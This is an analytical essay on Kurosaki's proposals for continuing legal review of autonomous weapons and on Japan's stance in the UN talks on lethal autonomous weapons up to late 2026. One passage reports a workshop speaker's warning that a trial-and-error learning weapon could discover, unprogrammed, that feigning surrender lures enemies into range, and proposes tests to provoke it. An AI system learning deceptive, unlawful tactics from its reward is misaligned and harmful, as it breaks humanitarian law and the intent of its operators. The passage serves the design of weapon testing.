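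He does not name the other provisions, but a footnote refers readers to his 2020 chapter on constant care. His call for 不断の審査 (constant review) also resembles the phrase 不断の注意 (constant care) in the Japanese text of Article 57, which suggests he has that article in mind. He presumably reasons that the duty of constant care continues after lawyers approve a weapon, so an army that retrains a drone must check what the retraining did and keep checking for as long as it uses the drone.

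This seems right but incomplete. Human Rights Watch, on the other side of the debate, also reads the duty of constant care as presupposing that attackers can foresee how their systems will perform. But the duty applies to military operations, so it is a weaker basis for checking a weapon that engineers retrain in peacetime. It also does not specify who should check the weapon, how often, or how much worse the weapon may get before the army has to withdraw it.

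Customary law could fill in those details, but slowly. A customary rule forms only when states act consistently because they believe the law requires it. States do not have to publish their weapons reviews and often keep them secret, which makes such a practice hard to prove.

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that any significant modification of a weapon requires a new legal review, and they cite a US Air Force policy to that effect. If retraining counts as a significant modification, the bread-van drone already needs a new review under the existing rule, and the gap Kurosaki describes is smaller than he suggests. His proposal would still matter for a weapon that changes through many small updates, none significant alone, and for a weapon whose surroundings have changed while its software has not.

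A bigger difficulty is that Kurosaki needs reviewers to ask whether a weapon can make a commander's judgement, which the traditional review does not cover, even if it is repeated every month. Reviewers ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether someone can aim it at a military target. Schmitt and Thurnher say that legal reviews generally leave out proportionality and precautions, because compliance with them depends on the circumstances of each attack.

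Kurosaki could reasonably answer that a fully autonomous weapon leaves no commander to deal with proportionality later. But that answer calls for a much broader review as well as a longer one, and the article is mostly about the length.

With four others, Kurosaki co-wrote *Study on an Operation Regulation Framework under International Humanitarian Law* (Tsujita, Sakuma and colleagues, 2022), which turned distinction, proportionality and precautions into indicators that a robot system can calculate. The robots were sentries meant to protect people from suicide bombers. They are a sensible place to start because a sentry at a checkpoint faces a limited set of situations, unlike a weapon that searches a city for a week.

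### Whether anyone can review a black box

Kurosaki describes the AI of 2022 as a black box that cannot show why it reached a decision, and he writes that explainable AI is something to hope for from future research. This concern still applies in 2026, even though language models now routinely generate reasons for their answers. Those reasons can be plausible without being what produced the answer, and a targeting system built on image recognition may provide no reason at all.

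People who work on military AI still treat the problem as unsolved. In a June 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch wrote that formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system behaves as specified, are hard to apply to probabilistic systems. Testers have to rely on simulations and field trials, which give only a partial picture, and they struggle to find where a failure began without an explanation of the output. The briefing covers AI that helps people choose targets and excludes autonomous weapons, but its points about testing apply at least as much to a weapon whose output nobody checks.

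Kurosaki's condition requires predictability and reliability, but not strictly an explanation of the weapon's decisions. In principle, a black box could show both through a long enough record of good decisions, just as armies trust experienced officers who cannot fully explain their instincts. But a test record covers only the situations tested, and new situations are common in war. An explanation would help reviewers judge how the weapon is likely to behave in them.

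At the Singapore workshop, Dora Velenczei described a behaviour that an ordinary test could easily miss. A system that learns by trial and error might find, without being programmed to, that feigning surrender brings the enemy within range. Feigning surrender to kill is perfidy, which IHL prohibits. NUS CIL reports that Velenczei proposed a special review in which testers examine what signals the system can send and what its training rewards, and then try to provoke the behaviour. Another speaker, Anviksha Pachori, criticised Article 36 much as Kurosaki had in 2022, saying that autonomous systems keep evolving after deployment. Pachori called for continuous review and measures to make the systems explainable.

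Others share Kurosaki's view on timing, but his proposal carries a risk that he does not discuss. It relies on data from real use, and Human Rights Watch complains that armed forces are already fielding AI faster than they can test it, making the battlefield a testing ground. A government that wants to field a weapon quickly could promise to fix it later and call that life-cycle review. Human Rights Watch insists that armed forces must establish how a system behaves before they field it. Kurosaki would probably agree, since he wants continuing review to supplement the first review, not replace it. The first review still has to be strict enough to keep a bad weapon out of service, and the competition between states that he describes gives every government a reason to relax it.

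### Chips, research and trade rules

In the article's last step, Kurosaki argues that a weapon reliable enough to pass continuing review needs advanced technology, which in turn needs a steady supply of semiconductors and other materials. He connects this to the economic security law that Japan passed in May 2022. Among other things, the law lets the government support supplies of critical goods, fund joint research with companies and universities, and keep sensitive patents secret. He warns that such measures restrict business and research and that the state has to strike a balance.

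Subsidies for domestic production can also conflict with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Those rules have security exceptions that cover, among other things, the arms trade and measures taken in wartime or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel interpreted the main exception for the first time, in a dispute about Russian restrictions on goods in transit. It took essential security interests to mean protecting a country's territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home, and left each state largely free to decide what its own interests are. Kurosaki does not say whether Japan's subsidies would qualify for an exception.

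The connection to IHL is loose, because a good supply of chips makes an autonomous weapon possible without making it lawful. He leaves out a closer connection. If a shortage forced a manufacturer to use a different sensor or processor, the weapon might sense or react differently, and the reviewers would have to test it again.

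## Japan's position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Kurosaki's 2022 article briefly analyses his own country's policy, starting from a Foreign Ministry web page of 4 November 2020. The ministry said there that Japan did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons without human involvement. It also said that weapons with some autonomy are valuable for security because they reduce human error and the number of people needed.

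Kurosaki concludes that Japan has not ruled out developing partly autonomous weapons in future, within the law. This is his inference, not an official statement, and although he advises the Ministry of Defense, he writes as a scholar. He is probably right, since a government that had rejected such weapons would have little reason to list their advantages. As support, he cites the government's innovation strategy of June 2022, which calls for research on applying AI to defence. This evidence is less direct, because such research could also mean software for maintenance or intelligence work.

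He also restates the pledge as covering weapons that humans cannot control, whereas the ministry referred to weapons without human involvement. A drone that picks and attacks its own targets but obeys a recall order is under some control, even though no human takes part in its decisions to attack. Kurosaki's wording would therefore not cover that drone, though the ministry's might.

### Statements and joint proposals up to 2023

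Japan has taken part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons since 2014. The talks fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons through separate protocols. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has conducted the talks. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result.

At the GGE's March 2019 meeting, Japan's disarmament ambassador, Nobushige Takamizawa, said that Japan had not developed fully autonomous weapons and had no plans to do so. He also mentioned benefits of autonomy under human oversight, such as saving labour and reducing collateral damage, according to the Associated Press story *In 'Killer Robots' debate, Japan shuns fully automated arms* (2019). The web page that Kurosaki quotes combined these two points a year and a half later.

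Japan then began making proposals with other states. On 7 March 2022 it joined Australia, Canada, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in proposing a set of principles and good practices. In March 2023 the same six states submitted "draft articles" on autonomous weapon systems, and Poland joined them that May.

The main source for Japan's views is its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on emerging technologies* (2024). Japan sent it to the UN on 24 May 2024, after the General Assembly had asked states for their views the previous December. The paper repeatedly refers to the draft articles. Article 1 deals with preventing the development and use of weapons that could never comply with IHL, Articles 2 to 5 contain measures based on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and Article 6 deals with accountability.

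The six states thus wanted to prohibit what IHL already rules out and regulate the rest. Japan relied on the articles in the same paper where it argued that the outcome of the talks did not need to be legally binding, though the word "articles" may suggest a treaty.

### What the 2024 working paper says

Japan describes the weapons under discussion as those that, once activated, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. It took this description from the draft articles. It opposes a definition based only on the degree of autonomy, because autonomy is a spectrum and the technology keeps changing. It also warns that rules aimed at particular technologies could discourage civilian research. Japan thinks states can make progress without an agreed definition by asking which functions would make a weapon unable to comply with IHL.

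According to the paper, states must not develop or use a weapon that cannot comply with the international humanitarian law rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. They should restrict other weapons as far as compliance requires, for example by limiting the types of targets and the area, duration and scale of an operation. A weapon might destroy or deactivate itself when its time runs out.

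Japan's paper concedes that human involvement "is not a concept explicitly stated in IHL per se", but concludes that it is required. Without it, a system might not do what its users intend, which could cause unexpected harm to civilians, and it could be hard to identify the commander or operator responsible. The paper adds that IHL binds the parties to a conflict, not their machines.

The paper therefore proposes that no state be permitted to develop or use lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement. This goes further than the 2019 and 2020 statements, which were about Japan's own plans. But the proposal covers far fewer weapons than the paper's description of autonomous weapons. The radar-hunting Harpy NG could fit the description if its attacks are lethal, but it probably does not operate "completely" without human involvement, because a human chooses its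 search area.

It is unclear how much human involvement would be enough. Somebody decides to launch almost any weapon, so if that decision were enough, the proposed ban would cover almost nothing. The paper seems to require more, since it says commanders and operators need enough information about the weapon to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and must work within a responsible chain of command. But Japan also says that what counts as meaningful involvement varies with the weapon and with technical progress. The paper does not settle, for example, whether an officer who sends a weapon to search a city for a week has exercised enough judgement over an attack on the sixth day.

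Japan's position is that humans cannot transfer responsibility to machines. The paper cites the GGE's 2022 report, under which a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits with these weapons. It also distinguishes an unlawful attack from an unlawful weapon, since a commander's use of a lawful weapon in breach of IHL does not by itself make the weapon illegal.

The paper's passage on weapons review begins with Article 36 and adds that it is important to review a weapon's "employment" as well. It leaves the method of review to each country and suggests that states share guidelines and good practices. Elsewhere, the paper recommends monitoring the capabilities that a system updates through self-learning. That would help with a drone that starts attacking bread vans after retraining, though the paper treats such monitoring as a way to reduce risk and not as part of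 the legal review.

Japan keeps the talks on autonomous weapons separate from discussions of military AI in general, since armed forces also use AI for tasks such as supporting decisions. In its views to the UN on military AI, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described a "Basic Policy" that lists seven areas for using AI, including detecting and identifying targets, command and control, and unmanned equipment. Under this policy, AI supports human decisions, and human involvement is essential. The Ministry of Defense also has 2025 guidelines on AI in equipment research, the stage at which Article 36 first applies.

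### Why Japan has not backed a treaty

Human Rights Watch (2019) noted that Japan often stressed the need for meaningful human control but did not support negotiating a new treaty. Japan was also not among the 29 countries then calling for a ban. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch urged Japan to take the lead because it had supported the treaties against antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions.

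The government explained its position in the 2024 paper by saying that the talks should produce "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules". It argued that rules work only if they are universal, so the states with the most advanced technology have to take part, and that in a difficult security environment this requires agreement by consensus. It suggested codes of conduct, guidelines and political declarations as alternatives to a treaty.

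The Diplomat (2019) attributed Japan's caution to the civilian uses of AI and the strategic importance of partly autonomous defence systems. It also said American military strategy seemed to influence Japan's policy, citing joint work on military drones with the United States and Israel. The first two motives fit the government's own statements. The third is harder to establish, because Japan could agree with the United States for its own reasons.

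Japan's position of supporting human control but not a treaty is consistent, because a state can support a norm while doubting that a treaty is the best way to spread it. A treaty that Russia, China and the United States refused to join would restrict Japan but not its most powerful neighbours.

But this argument has limits, because a political declaration would not legally bind those neighbours either. Japan also joined the landmine and cluster-munition treaties even though those three powers did not. And a treaty that banned only weapons operating completely without human involvement would hardly constrain Japan, which says it does not intend to build them. Its caution makes more sense if it expects a treaty to also restrict the partly autonomous systems it values.

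Japan's later statements have been less explicit about whether the rules should be legally binding. In a paper for a CCW meeting in November 2025, the Government of Japan (2025) called for "effective rules" and a balance between security and humanitarian concerns, without repeating that the rules need not be binding. The omission may be a sign of flexibility, but the paper was short and also covered several other weapons.

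### The talks in 2026

In 2023 the CCW's member states gave the GGE three years to agree on "elements" of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. From 2024 onwards, the Dutch chair developed a draft known as the rolling text. By September 2026, 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, had said the text was a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Japan participated actively, speaking at least five times at the March session.

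The GGE adopted its report on 4 September. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the text. The GGE's description of these weapons is close to Japan's, but it excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. The GGE calls for a responsible human chain of command and limits on targets, duration, area and scale. Where feasible, people should be able to stop or disable the weapon. States should also guard against biased data and users' tendency to trust a machine too much.

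Much of this matches Japan's 2024 paper, but other states had made similar proposals, so it may not have come from Japan. The text is weaker on prohibitions. The ICRC complained that the experts had only confirmed general principles of IHL and had not agreed on what to ban or restrict. By the ICRC's account, then, the experts also did not agree to a new ban on weapons without any human involvement, which Japan had proposed.

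The ICRC wanted two bans in particular, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The ban on unpredictable weapons comes close to Kurosaki's condition of predictability and reliability. The ban on targeting people would apply even to a weapon that followed IHL perfectly, so his argument about compliance gives it little support.

Three days after the GGE finished, Ambassador Tomiko Ichikawa welcomed its report at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference. She said it was essential to continue the talks within the CCW and to work towards rules "that can command consensus" (Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament, *Statement delivered by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko*, 2026). She did not ask for treaty negotiations or repeat the 2024 remark about legally binding rules.

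The UN General Assembly can act by majority vote, unlike the CCW. On 29 October its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to adopt a draft resolution urging the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Japan did not vote against it, but 日本時事新聞 does not report whether it voted in favour. Even a vote in favour would not show that Japan supports a binding treaty, because Automated Decision Research counts only 130 states that do, so at least 33 of the 163 votes came from other states.

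The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The United States proposed a non-binding document, arguing that states could update it easily and apply it without waiting for ratification. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a new protocol within a year. Just before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act decisively would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

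The conference adopted neither plan. It told the GGE to write an instrument by consensus, again without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report in 2028 with a recommendation on its legal form. This is some progress, because the experts will now write the instrument itself rather than just its elements. But Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

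The result is close to what Ichikawa asked for in September, since the talks stay in the CCW and continue by consensus. 日本時事新聞 found no published record of what Japan said at the conference. The next GGE session begins on 1 March 2027, and Japan will have to decide whether it could accept a binding protocol because of the group's recommendation.

### Where Kurosaki and the government agree and differ

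Kurosaki and the Japanese government both judge autonomous weapons by existing international humanitarian law, and neither treats autonomy as unlawful in itself. Both stress predictability and reliability. They also agree that the parties to a war, not their machines, have the duty to obey the law.

Kurosaki and the Japanese government both think that checks should continue throughout a weapon's life. On this point, Kurosaki drew on a government text, the six-state principles of March 2022. There is no comparable evidence that he influenced Japan's policy. Japan's 2024 paper does not cite him, and similar wording would not be enough to show influence.

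Kurosaki wants stricter weapons review than Japan does. If his argument for constant review were accepted, a state that stopped checking a weapon after fielding it could be breaking the law. Japan calls review at the employment stage important but leaves the method to each government. Japan's approach is easier for other states to accept, but it gives them little means of judging whether a review was adequate.

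Kurosaki takes no position in his 2022 article on what form future rules should take. He lists the choice between a treaty, a political document and a code of conduct as one of the points on which states disagree, so the article is not evidence that he shares Japan's caution about a treaty.

Japan's paper differs most clearly from Kurosaki's 2020 chapter on a special computer law. Japan says that states must maintain a "human-centric" principle in the military use of new technology, under which AI should improve human abilities and never dominate people. In his chapter, Kurosaki calls the human-centred structure of IHL a product of history and looks for an alternative. The two phrases are about different things, although they sound like opposites. Japan's describes how people should use technology, and Kurosaki's describes whom the law expects to make decisions. A robot that scouts a house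 under remote control would be human-centred in both senses.

Kurosaki's chapter and Japan's position conflict over a machine that decides by itself whether an attack is proportionate. The chapter explores how the law could accept that decision, while Japan would prohibit the weapon if no human were involved. Part of Japan's case depends on the state of technology. Japan's paper says that "at least in the present moment" such weapons have not necessarily reached the stage of ensuring compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL), and better machines could change that. But Japan also requires human involvement because it is humans who can be held accountable under IHL, so even a machine that judged proportionality better than any officer would not meet that requirement.
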